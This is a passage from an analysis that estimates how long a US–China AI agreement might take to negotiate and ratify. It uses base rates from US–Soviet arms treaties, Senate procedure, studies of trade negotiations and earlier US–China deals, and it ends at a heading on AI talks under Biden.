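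### Whether the Senate is the bottleneck

The Senate was the main obstacle less often than its reputation suggests. It approved START I in 14 months, but the treaty took effect only 26 months after that, delayed by a condition Russia had set and by the former Soviet republics. The Threshold Test Ban was delayed mainly by the need for better verification. The Senate took three years to approve START II and the Russian parliament took another four, and the treaty then failed because of the dispute over missile defense. Opposition in the Senate may have stopped SALT II, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan makes it impossible to be sure.

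Legislatures also delay lesser agreements. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on their maritime boundary. The Senate approved it in September 1991 by 86 votes to 6, but Russia's parliament has never approved it.

The Senate can also affect a treaty without voting on it. The prospect of defeat kept Clinton from submitting the 1997 agreements. Presidents also leave out terms that they know a third of the Senate would oppose, and may decide not to negotiate a treaty at all. None of these effects appear in a table of votes, but the record does suggest that once a president has signed a treaty and is actively seeking approval, there is a good chance of a vote within a year.

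Ratification by China would probably be less of a problem. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves China's treaties, and it is very unlikely to refuse one that the party leadership wants. The Soviet legislature was similar, and the long delays in Moscow came only after Russia had a parliament that could defy its president. But China's leaders can still delay ratification if they have second thoughts. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it.

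### Ways round the two-thirds vote

A president who wants a binding agreement without a two-thirds vote can ask Congress to approve it by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Nixon did this with the SALT I Interim Agreement, which passed the Senate by 88–2 and the House by 329–7. Opponents can filibuster a joint resolution, so in practice it may need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress can also add demands to the resolution, as it did in 1972 with Jackson's amendment on equal limits.

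A president can also make some agreements without a vote in Congress, as with the Hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 study finds that such agreements can override state law but probably cannot override an earlier act of Congress. Political commitments give the president the most freedom. George H. W. Bush neither consulted nor informed the Senate before he announced the cuts in short-range weapons in September 1991.

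US law restricts these options for weapons agreements. A 1961 provision of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title bars the government from obligating the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation. Congress narrowed the rule in 1994 by adding the words about military significance. The rule probably doesn't cover political commitments, because they create no legal obligation.

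It is unclear which AI agreements the rule would cover. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds", so a binding ban on certain autonomous weapons would very likely fall under the rule. An incident channel would not be covered, because it limits no weapons. A cap on companies' compute is harder to classify, because a private data center is not a weapon even if the armed forces use the models trained there.

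It may not matter much whether a compute cap is legally classified as a treaty, since the government would need a law to enforce it. Congress would have to create penalties for companies that broke the limit, fund inspections and probably give foreign inspectors access to private property. Even a treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate would therefore need a law passed by both houses. A joint resolution could both approve the agreement and provide the enforcement powers, which makes it more practical for a compute cap.

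| Form | What it needs from Congress | Arms control example | AI agreement it could suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators present | INF Treaty | Limits on military AI that are meant to outlast one president |
| Joint resolution | Majorities in both houses, and perhaps 60 votes in the Senate | SALT I Interim Agreement | A cap on compute |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | No vote | Agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An incident channel |
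| Political commitment | No vote | Cuts in short-range weapons, 1991 | A promise to keep humans in control of military decisions |

The Senate sometimes objects when a president avoids a vote. In 1990 the State Department was inclined to treat the settlement that ended the Allied powers' remaining rights in Germany as an executive agreement. The Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, insisted that it was a treaty. The administration gave in, and the Senate approved it 98–0, less than a month after the signing. This suggests that the treaty route can be quick when nearly everyone agrees, but few people would expect that much support for an AI agreement with China.

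### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will be well short of two thirds of the Senate, so an AI treaty would need substantial support from both parties. A Democratic Senate under a Republican president has been a fairly good combination for arms control. Democratic-controlled Senates approved the ABM Treaty for Nixon, the INF Treaty for Reagan and START I for George H. W. Bush.

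Those votes took place in a less partisan era, though, and they concerned the Soviet Union. Kreps and colleagues expect polarization to make approval harder to win, mainly for Democratic presidents, and some Democrats may not want to give Trump a success. Many senators in both parties are also hawkish on China. Trump's signature would reassure them only if they believed he would refuse a bad deal. If they thought he wanted an agreement to announce at a summit, he would face the same doubts as a dovish president.

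Democrats will also choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so they could hold up a joint resolution or add their own AI rules to it. Trump would then have to accept those rules or lose the agreement.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2029, and Trump leaves office 17 days later. If the Senate took as long as it did with New START, he would have to sign a treaty by about mid-April 2028 to get a vote before this Congress ends. That vote would come after the presidential election. If he signed later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would probably have to start again under a new president, who might want a review first.

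An executive agreement or a political commitment would avoid this timetable, but Congress would still control funding, as it did when it blocked early cuts under START II. It could refuse to fund an AI incident channel, though the cost would be small and a refusal seems unlikely.

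## Turning the cases into base rates

To turn the seven weapons treaties of 1972–2010 into a base rate for speed, a forecaster needs the dates of each treaty's first negotiating session, signature and entry into force.

### The dates

Signature and entry into force are easy to date, and the Arms Control Association gives nearly all of these dates in one table. The date of the first negotiating session is also clear for four of the agreements. *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a US government chronology, confirms the dates for SALT I and START I, and the encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty* confirms the one for INF.

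The three later treaties are harder to date. *START Follow On Sessions* (Lewis, 2009) lists a meeting of experts on New START in Geneva in November 2008, and counting from then would add six months. *U.S., Russia Continue Talks on START* (Arms Control Association) dates the first full round to 18 May 2009 rather than 19 May, which makes no difference.

START II had no clear first session. George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin settled its main limits in a Joint Understanding on 17 June 1992, and the United States sent a draft treaty in July. According to the Federation of American Scientists, high-level delegations met in Moscow on 5–7 October, and detailed bargaining over the text began only on 21 December, 13 days before the signing. The October meeting best fits the definition of a first session. The treaty was signed three months after that meeting and six and a half months after the Joint Understanding.

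The six months given earlier for the Moscow Treaty run from George W. Bush's announcement in November 2001. The Congressional Research Service says talks began in January 2002, which makes it about four months.

| Treaty | First session | Signature | Months to signature | Entry into force | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (ABM Treaty) | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 30 | 3 Oct 1972 | 35 |
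| SALT II | 21 Nov 1972 | 18 June 1979 | 79 | Never | – |
| INF | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 72 | 1 June 1988 | 78 |
| START I | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 109 | 5 Dec 1994 | 149 |
| START II | 5 Oct 1992 | 3 Jan 1993 | 3 | Never | – |
| Moscow Treaty | Jan 2002 | 24 May 2002 | 4 | 1 June 2003 | 17 |
| New START | 19 May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 11 | 5 Feb 2011 | 21 |

### Time to signature

The seven durations are 3, 4, 11, 30, 72, 79 and 109 months. The median is 30 months and the mean is 44, pulled up by START I, which accounts for more than a third of the 308-month total. The median is the better estimate of the time by which a treaty is as likely as not to be signed.

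But 30 months is not typical. Three treaties took less than a year, three took six years or more, and only SALT I fell in between. The three quick ones all came after START I, when negotiators could rely on its text or inspections. The four treaties that the two countries started negotiating before 1992 took a median of 76 months.

The gap matters when updating a forecast during talks. Three of the seven treaties were signed less than a year after talks began. If a year passes without a signature, only the four slow cases are still comparable, and their median of 76 months leaves more than five years to go. A forecaster who started with 30 months and subtracted the 12 that had passed would instead expect a signature in 18 months.

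### Time to entry into force

The five treaties that took effect needed 17, 21, 35, 78 and 149 months. Their median is 35 months, but this leaves out SALT II and START II, so it is relevant to a new treaty only if that treaty also takes effect.

A forecaster can include SALT II and START II by counting them as not in force up to a cut-off date. The calculation can be done by hand. The forecaster lists the seven agreements in order of the month in which each entered into force or was cut off, and after each event counts how many are still not in force. The cut-off for SALT II is 3 January 1980, when Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate. For START II it is 14 June 2002, when Russia declared that it was no longer bound, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*.

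| Months since first session | Event | Not in force | Share not in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Talks open | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| 17 | Moscow Treaty takes effect | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 21 | New START takes effect | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| 35 | ABM Treaty takes effect | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| 78 | INF Treaty takes effect | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| 85 | Carter shelves SALT II | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| 116 | Russia gives up START II | 3 of 7 | 43% |
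| 149 | START I takes effect | 2 of 7 | 29% |

The median time to entry into force is 78 months, when the share of treaties not yet in force falls below one half. That is more than twice the median for the five successes alone. The last row matches the base rate of five in seven for ever taking effect. Four treaties were still not in force three years after their first session, and two of them never took effect.

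Statisticians often handle unfinished cases with the Kaplan–Meier method, which removes each case from the count at its cut-off date and assumes it would have gone on like the rest. Here the method gives the same median, but the end of the curve is misleading. By month 149 only START I would be left in the count, and when it took effect the share still waiting would drop to zero, as if every treaty eventually succeeded. If the SALT II cut-off were moved to May 1986, when Reagan stopped observing its limits, the final share would be 21 percent instead. The method suits cases that are still pending, but governments had given up on SALT II and START II, so it is better to keep them in the count as failures.

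### Starting dates, pauses and narrow agreements

A forecaster will often have to start from an announcement, because no delegations have met yet. The nearest equivalents for the seven treaties are:

- SALT I: the joint announcement of 1 July 1968
- SALT II: the Interim Agreement of May 1972, in which both sides promised to continue negotiating
- INF: the agreement of 23 September 1981 to open formal talks
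- START I: Reagan's speech of 9 May 1982, though only one side was speaking
- START II: the Joint Understanding of June 1992
- Moscow Treaty: a promise of "intensive consultations" that Bush and Putin made in Genoa in July 2001
- New START: Obama and Medvedev's meeting of 1 April 2009

Counting from these dates raises the mean by only five months, but the median goes from 30 to 47. Almost all of the change comes from SALT I, which is the middle case under both rules and was delayed by an invasion and a change of president. SALT I could also be counted from April 1970, when the main negotiations opened, because the two governments described its first session as a "preliminary discussion" (Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*). That would make it about 25 months.

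Without the roughly 15 months when the Soviet Union had suspended the INF and START talks, INF took 57 months to sign and START I took 94. The median time to signature stays at 30 months, because both treaties are still well above it. The median time to entry into force falls from 78 months to 62, but a forecaster who used the lower figure would be assuming that neither side suspends talks.

Including narrow agreements changes the base rate most. Six of them took roughly 6 to 22 months: the 1963 Hotline, the 1971 accidents and Hotline agreements (counted as one), Incidents at Sea, the Prevention of Nuclear War, the Hotline fax link and the Risk Reduction Centers. These durations are measured from different starting points, so the combined figures are only a rough guide.

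| Calculation | Mean months to signature | Median months to signature | Median months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven treaties, from first session | 44 | 30 | 78 |
| Seven treaties, from the announcement of talks | 49 | 47 | 80 |
| Seven treaties, without the 1983–85 suspension | 40 | 30 | 62 |
| Seven treaties and six narrow agreements | 29 | 11 | 21 |

Two other narrow cases, the Limited Test Ban and the launch notification agreement, took either a few weeks or about five years, depending on the starting point. Adding both leaves the median time to signature between 11 and 13 months, whichever starting points are used. This mixed median is not much use because it falls between the times for small agreements, which usually took less than a year, and weapons treaties, which often took more than six years. A forecaster should use the figures for the kind of agreement being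 negotiated or, if that isn't known, weight the two forecasts by the estimated chance of each kind.

### Talks that produced nothing

All seven treaties were signed because the list includes only signed treaties. In the Carter years alone, the United States and the Soviet Union held at least four sets of talks that ended without an agreement.

The talks on naval forces in the Indian Ocean were the shortest. Delegations first met in Moscow in June 1977, according to a note to Warnke's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, and the Americans had a draft agreement by September. By January 1978 Washington was more worried about Soviet activity in the Horn of Africa. The Joint Chiefs wanted to postpone the next round, but Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* recommended going ahead with no new concessions and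 a stiff warning about the Horn. The delegations met that February and did not meet again.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons opened in Helsinki in June 1978, as NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* reported. Eleven months later Vance told Dobrynin that they were making progress and the delegations had begun a joint draft text (Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). He hoped for an agreement by the Vienna summit, but the two sides did not reach one, partly because they could not settle what counted as an anti-satellite weapon and partly because Moscow wanted the agreement to cover the American space shuttle. Hafner, writing while the talks were suspended, still thought the prospects were good. The INF delegations also had a joint draft, and they signed a treaty six months later. Since joint drafts preceded both outcomes, a forecaster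 should not take one as proof that a treaty is close.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a comprehensive test ban from 1977 to November 1980. The Office of the Historian describes disputes over on-site inspections, which the Soviets refused, and over monitoring stations in Britain, which the British opposed. Early in the Reagan administration, a British minister told Parliament that no date had been set for another round (Hansard's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). In March 1982 the administration announced that a comprehensive ban remained an American objective (Hansard, 1982), but the three governments never resumed the talks. The Carter-era talks on chemical weapons also stalled over inspections, and over accusations that the Soviets and their allies were using such weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

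A fifth failure was the group on defenses and space, which met alongside the INF and START talks from March 1985 and never produced a treaty.

Adding these five failures to the seven treaties gives twelve negotiations. Seven (58 percent) led to a signed treaty, and five (42 percent) led to one that took effect. It took 79 months for half of the twelve to produce a signature, compared with 30 months for the treaties alone. These figures are a little too pessimistic, because a list that includes a failed test ban should also include the test treaties signed in 1963, 1974 and 1976, all of which eventually took effect. With those three, 10 of 15 negotiations (67 percent) led to a signature and 8 of 15 (53 percent) to entry into force. The list probably still omits some failures, because historians write less about unsuccessful talks.

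Even the longer list omits START III, because it never had a first session. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework in March 1997, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads and measures to destroy the warheads themselves, which no earlier treaty had required. They planned to begin negotiating once START II took effect, and later agreed to begin once it was ratified. That September the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote that he expected START III to be in force well before the end of 2003. Officials held consultations from 1997 to 2000, according to armscontrol.ru, but formal negotiations never opened. A forecaster who starts from announcements has to count START III as a failure, while one who starts from first sessions would leave it out. Extensions raise the same problem. For example, the Trump administration failed to negotiate a short-term extension of New START in 2020,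 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

### Years with no talks

Sokov counts about five years without talks in 1969–1991 and about five years of talks since. By that count, the two countries were negotiating for roughly three quarters of the first period and 15 percent of the second. He includes only talks in which delegations meet daily for weeks or months so that they can ask questions and work out solutions. This excludes the strategic stability dialogue that followed New START, in which senior officials usually met twice a year for a day or two. Counting those meetings would raise the second figure, though they allowed little more than an exchange of formal statements.

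The treaty dates show the same change. After signing SALT I, the two countries waited six months for the first session on their next treaty. The wait was 29 months after SALT II, 14 months after START I, nine years after START II and seven years after the Moscow Treaty. Since signing New START in April 2010, they have gone more than 16 years without opening talks on another treaty.

The time from first session to signature leaves out the wait for talks to begin. After signing START II in January 1993, the United States and Russia did not sign another strategic arms treaty until May 2002, more than nine years later, and the negotiations took only about four months of that. Forecasters who predict the length of talks accurately can still miss the signing date by years if they don't also estimate whether and when talks will begin.

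### How much seven cases can support

The median time to signature is 30 months, but removing a single treaty can change it substantially. Removing any one of the three quickest raises it to 51 months, and removing any one of the three slowest lowers it to about 20. Removing SALT I raises it to about 41 months, halfway between New START and INF, though no treaty took close to 41 months.

Suppose the seven treaties were independent draws from a large population of similar negotiations. Each would then have an even chance of being shorter than the population's median duration, as with a coin toss. Seven tosses have 128 possible results, and 8 of them have at most one head. So there is a 1 in 16 chance that at most one treaty falls below the median, and the same chance that at most one falls above it. In the other 87.5 percent of cases, the median lies between the second shortest and second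 longest durations, which here are 4 and 79 months.

The success rate is not much more certain. A forecaster who began with no view about how often such treaties take effect, and then learned that five of seven had, should put 90 percent probability on the true rate being between 40 and 89 percent.

Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because the seven cases are not independent. The INF and START I talks stopped within about two weeks of each other, for the same reason, and resumed on the same day. The three later treaties all depended on START I. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2013) notes that progress on strategic arms was often slow and depended on the state of the wider relationship. Progress sped up as the Cold War ended and slowed again in the 1990s. The seven treaties are probably closer to three observations than seven, all involving the same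 two countries: détente in the 1970s, the end of the Cold War, and the period since 2000.

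## Are two-party talks faster than multilateral ones?

The United States negotiated each of these seven treaties with one other government. A US–China AI agreement would start out the same way, and many people would expect it to come sooner than a multilateral agreement (one among three or more governments). If the two kinds take about as long, a forecaster can also use multilateral agreements as past cases, and there are far more of them than US–Soviet ones.

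### Why two parties might be quicker, and why they might not

Fewer governments can refuse a draft in two-party talks. Suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. Two governments would both accept it 81 percent of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35 percent of the time. This happened on a small scale with START I, which was delayed after the Soviet collapse because three more governments had to approve it.

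Two rivals may also have similar stakes. Each superpower had weapons the other wanted to limit, so each had something to trade. In a large group, many governments have little to offer, and some would rather leave the burdens of an agreement to others. Two leaders can also settle a dispute in person or through someone they trust, as Nixon and Brezhnev did through Kissinger and Dobrynin. That would have been very hard among a dozen governments.

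But with only two parties, either can stop the talks, as the Soviet delegation did when it walked out of the INF talks. In 2010, China postponed its two-party trade talks with Norway after the Nobel Peace Prize went to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident (Mölders 2016, *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*). A larger group can often go ahead without a reluctant member, as the parties to the Limited Test Ban did without France and China.

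Two-party talks can also depend on governments that aren't taking part. The INF Treaty needed the consent of the five NATO countries that hosted the American missiles.

### Guest's estimate

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used both two-party and multilateral cases to estimate how long a US–China agreement to regulate the training of powerful AI models would take. He had in mind an agreement that would probably involve intrusive verification. He averaged the negotiating times within each of five reference classes and gave each class a weight.

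| Reference class | Weight | Mean years | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic nuclear agreements | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the NPT to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
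| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute 1.9 of those years, and without them the average falls to about 3.3. Under a safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country without nuclear weapons is not making any. Each agreement is between one country and the agency, so the slowest class in the table consists of two-party agreements. Their durations also cover more than negotiation, running from when a country joins the NPT, possibly long before anyone discusses a text, through ratification. A forecast of the time from first session to signature should leave this class out.

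The remaining four classes took similar lengths of time, and the two-party nuclear class, at 3.4 years, is slower than both multilateral ones. Guest's figure fits the record here, since the six strategic treaties, without INF, average 3.3 years from first session to signature. But the multilateral talks are counted from a written proposal, which usually comes before the first session. Counting the nuclear treaties from a proposal too would make their average even longer, and would roughly double the time for SALT I.

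This does not show that larger groups negotiate faster. The multilateral classes include many subjects far easier than missiles. They also overlap, because every agreement in the great-power class is also in the wider class. Half the total weight is therefore based on one body of data, and the five averages are not independent evidence. Guest acknowledged that some agreements appear in more than one class, which makes the spread of outcomes look narrower than it is.

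Guest adjusted down from 4.5 years to about four, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years. He did so mainly because he expected fear of an AI catastrophe to make leaders hurry. He gave less weight to the possibility that leaders would take their time to learn which safety measures work.

Guest counts his four years from the point at which policy elites and the public have become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures are possible, not from today or the first session. He also assumes that the United States and China then negotiate seriously. He put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent, even if that alarm had spread in both countries and advocates of AI safety were pushing hard for an agreement. He got this figure by multiplying a 60 percent chance that the United States and some of its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 percent chance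 that talks with China would follow.

Guest also thought it 70 percent likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or the governments would mostly be following it informally. That seems optimistic, since only two of the seven, the ABM and INF treaties, entered into force that quickly. Counting informal compliance would improve the record somewhat, but a government may be unwilling to let inspectors into its data centers before it has to.

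Guest doubted that Washington and Beijing could simply agree between themselves. He gave a 30 percent chance that a purely two-party agreement would be the easiest form to achieve, and a 50 percent chance that the easiest would be a two-step process, in which the United States first reaches an informal understanding with its allies and the group then negotiates with China. He reasoned that China would not want limits that left out close American allies able to build advanced AI, such as Britain. If the allies are hard to coordinate, the two-party form becomes more attractive.

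### What the statistical studies found

Economists and political scientists have compared larger numbers of negotiations, mostly on trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional trade deals from 1988 to 2009, from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal. The talks lasted 28 months on average and took longer with more parties. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of parties made a deal about 36 percent less likely at any given point in the talks.

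Two-party talks reached a deal at about 2.8 times the rate of the others. But when Moser and Rose also accounted for the number of parties, having exactly two made no clear further difference, so two-party talks seem to have been faster because they had fewer parties. Talks between countries in different regions reached a deal at about half the rate of talks within one region, roughly the same handicap as going from two parties to six. The United States and China would have that handicap in a trade negotiation even without other parties.

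In the same paper's list of world trade rounds, the first five averaged 25 participants and 11 months, while the next three averaged 96 participants and 67 months. But the later rounds also covered many more subjects, so the number of participants cannot explain all of the extra time.

In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990, with a median length of about 21 months. They found a much smaller effect than Moser and Rose did, with each extra member adding about 2 percent to the length of the talks. If a two-party negotiation grew to seven parties, Lechner and Wüthrich's estimate would make it about 12 percent longer. Moser and Rose's would make it about 2.2 times as long, provided the rate of reaching a deal stayed constant over time. Moser and Rose's estimate is probably the better guide for small groups because it lets the effect of each added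 party shrink as the group grows, whereas Lechner and Wüthrich's adds the same percentage each time.

Mölders also found that two-party trade deals were significantly faster, but that agreements with more provisions took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. In Lechner and Wüthrich's data, talks among democracies tended to last longer when the deal went further beyond what the parties had accepted before, but talks among less democratic countries did not. Stronger procedures for settling disputes had no significant effect on the length of talks. This is weak evidence about how verification affects the length of arms control talks, because settling trade disputes doesn't involve inspecting military bases.

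Trade deals also differ greatly from a security agreement between rivals. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) covers 168 agreements on many subjects, including security. It uses data from the project introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006), and Guest took both his multilateral averages from Simonelli's dataset. Simonelli tested the number of parties among other factors, but the main finding was that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. Perhaps governments leave a security proposal to an organization when none of them wants it badly enough to lead, in which case the organization does not cause the delay. Since every agreement in the sample was multilateral, the study cannot show whether two parties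 would have been faster.

### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) uses a simple model to show that even two-party talks can deadlock for a long time. Two governments would both gain from an agreement, but they prefer different terms. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in, and both go without the benefits until one does. After they agree, each is tempted to cheat, but the threat of losing future cooperation deters them.

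Political scientists had argued that governments cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a cheater then has more to lose. Fearon accepts that caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes one harder to reach. Better terms are worth more if they will apply for decades, so each side has more reason to wait for them.

The model gives a formula for the average wait when neither side gives in at once:

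Expected wait in years = G ÷ [r × (1 + C − G)]

Here G is how much more a government gains each year from its own preferred terms than from the other side's, C is the two governments' combined yearly cost of having no agreement, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. Fearon sets the total yearly benefit that the two sides divide under an agreement at 1. With G at 1, C at 10 and r at 10 percent, the average wait is one year. Halving r to 5 percent doubles the wait to two years. Halving G, with r still at 10 percent, cuts it to about six months.

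The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon says bargaining theory has no clear answer when the sides can offer compromises in between. It also leaves out other causes of delay he lists, including technical complexity, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to win support at home. The formula is therefore best read as showing only the direction of each effect.

The best test of that direction, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014), supports Fearon. In its random sample of agreements on different subjects, governments spent twice as long bargaining over agreements with no end date as over those with an end date or a short expected life. Part of the gap may arise because governments choose short terms for matters that are easy to settle anyway. SALT II doesn't fit the pattern, since it took 6.6 years to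 negotiate and would have expired six and a half years after its signing.

Working out the inspections added a year or two to START I, but Fearon also argues that if neither side can detect cheating, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, since no agreement would hold. In his account, reconnaissance satellites solved that problem in the 1960s and made SALT I possible. The two governments then mostly argued about who would give way on missile defenses and missile numbers. Poor verification may therefore keep talks from opening at all, and lists of completed negotiations would not show that delay.

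### How much the number of parties explains

Two-party talks are probably faster than multilateral talks on the same subject, as the trade studies suggest. But two-party talks on strategic weapons took at least as long as the average multilateral agreement in Guest's data, because the subject of the talks mattered more than the number of parties.

All seven US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties had two parties, yet they took anywhere from 3 to 109 months to sign, so the number of parties explains none of that difference. Scope and verification explain much of it, as the contrast between START I and the Moscow Treaty shows. An agreement's planned duration probably matters less than scope and verification but is worth including in a forecast. The doubling that Bearce and colleagues found is about as large as the effect Moser and Rose estimated for going from two parties to six or seven.

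The US–Soviet record already reflects two-party talks, so forecasters who start from it should not shorten their estimate just because a US–China agreement would have only two parties. They should lengthen it if more governments have to sign. With half a dozen allies or chip-making countries involved, the talks could take anywhere from a little longer to more than twice as long. The two governments would probably save more time by giving the agreement a narrow subject, simple checks and an expiry date than by keeping other countries out.

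## How long US–China agreements have taken, and where the AI talks stand

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting each other's weapons, but since the late 1990s they have made deals on trade, military encounters, climate and cyber theft. The same two governments would have to negotiate an AI agreement.

### Two trade deals

In July 1986 China applied to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995. It had to agree terms with the existing members, and the United States was the most demanding. The talks stalled after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji offered large concessions in Washington, but Bill Clinton doubted that Congress would accept the deal and turned it down. A month later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy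 in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident, and Beijing suspended the talks until September. The two governments signed a deal on 15 November 1999.

American companies would get the agreement's full benefits only if Congress made normal trade relations with China permanent, though Congress did not vote on the agreement itself. The House voted to do so by 237 to 197 in May 2000, and the Senate by 83 to 15 that September. China still had to finish its talks with other WTO members before it joined on 11 December 2001. It is still a member, though the United States has since raised tariffs on Chinese goods far above the limits it agreed to in the WTO.

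Donald Trump's first trade war led to the Phase One agreement. Cabinet-level talks opened in Beijing on 3 May 2018 and broke down a year later, when the Americans accused China of going back on parts of the text. In October 2019 the two sides agreed on a partial deal. They signed it on 15 January 2020, and it took effect a month later without a vote in Congress. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. It bought less than 60 percent of the promised total. The pandemic probably explains part of the shortfall, but the targets were also very high.

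### Military encounters

In October 1994 the American carrier Kitty Hawk and a Chinese submarine tracked each other in the Yellow Sea, and American officials began looking for an agreement with China like the Incidents at Sea agreement they had with Moscow. Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a deal in October 1997, and their defense ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998. It set up regular meetings on safety but contained no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

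Xi Jinping proposed stronger measures to Barack Obama in June 2013. In November 2014 the two governments announced two memoranda that were not legally binding, one on advance notice of major military activities and one on behavior when ships meet. They added rules for aircraft in September 2015. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

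China has also stopped using these channels when relations were bad. It canceled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The two defense ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, his Chinese counterpart declined. Whether an AI incident channel opens and whether the two countries use it in a crisis are therefore separate questions for a forecaster.

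### Climate and commercial hacking

The 2014 climate announcement came after about nine months of private talks. On 12 November Obama said the United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Each government had largely chosen its own target, much as the United States and Russia did in the Moscow Treaty. The announcement helped produce the Paris Agreement a year later. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, Joe Biden rejoined it in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in his second term.

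The commitment on commercial hacking took even less time if counted from August 2015, but the two governments had opened a working group on cyber issues in July 2013. China suspended the group in May 2014, when the United States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking. In late August 2015, with Xi due to visit within weeks, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. Beijing sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington on 9 September. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial gain.

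The security firm FireEye later found far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, although the decline had begun in 2014, before the deal. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of violating it. The commitment may have reduced the theft for a while, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the indictments and Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military.

### Nuclear talks

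On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. There was no second round, and on 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had suspended discussions about one because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

In the latest step, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November 2026. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), extends the dialogue to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. In the timeline used for the Soviet cases, this counts as an agreement to talk at most.

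### The durations

| Deal | Start of the count | Signed or announced | Months | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO entry terms | China's application, July 1986 | 15 November 1999 | 160 | Executive agreement, followed by a vote in Congress on trade status |
| Maritime safety | Kitty Hawk encounter, October 1994 | 19 January 1998 | 39 | Executive agreement |
| Military encounters | Xi's proposal, June 2013 | November 2014 | 17 | Political commitments |
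| Climate targets | Private talks, February 2014 | 12 November 2014 | 9 | Political commitment |
| Commercial hacking | Working group, July 2013 | 25 September 2015 | 26 | Political commitment |
| Phase One | Cabinet-level talks, May 2018 | 15 January 2020 | 20 | Executive agreement |

The median for these US–China agreements is 23 months. That figure is rough because most of the deals had no clear first session, so each count starts from the earliest reasonable date. Counted from the last push before each deal, the median is about three months. The final talks took two weeks for the hacking agreement, about two months for the WTO agreement, and about three months each for Phase One and the maritime agreement. The shorter figure is useful for forecasting only once both governments want to finish, and they usually show that late.

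### The AI talks under Biden

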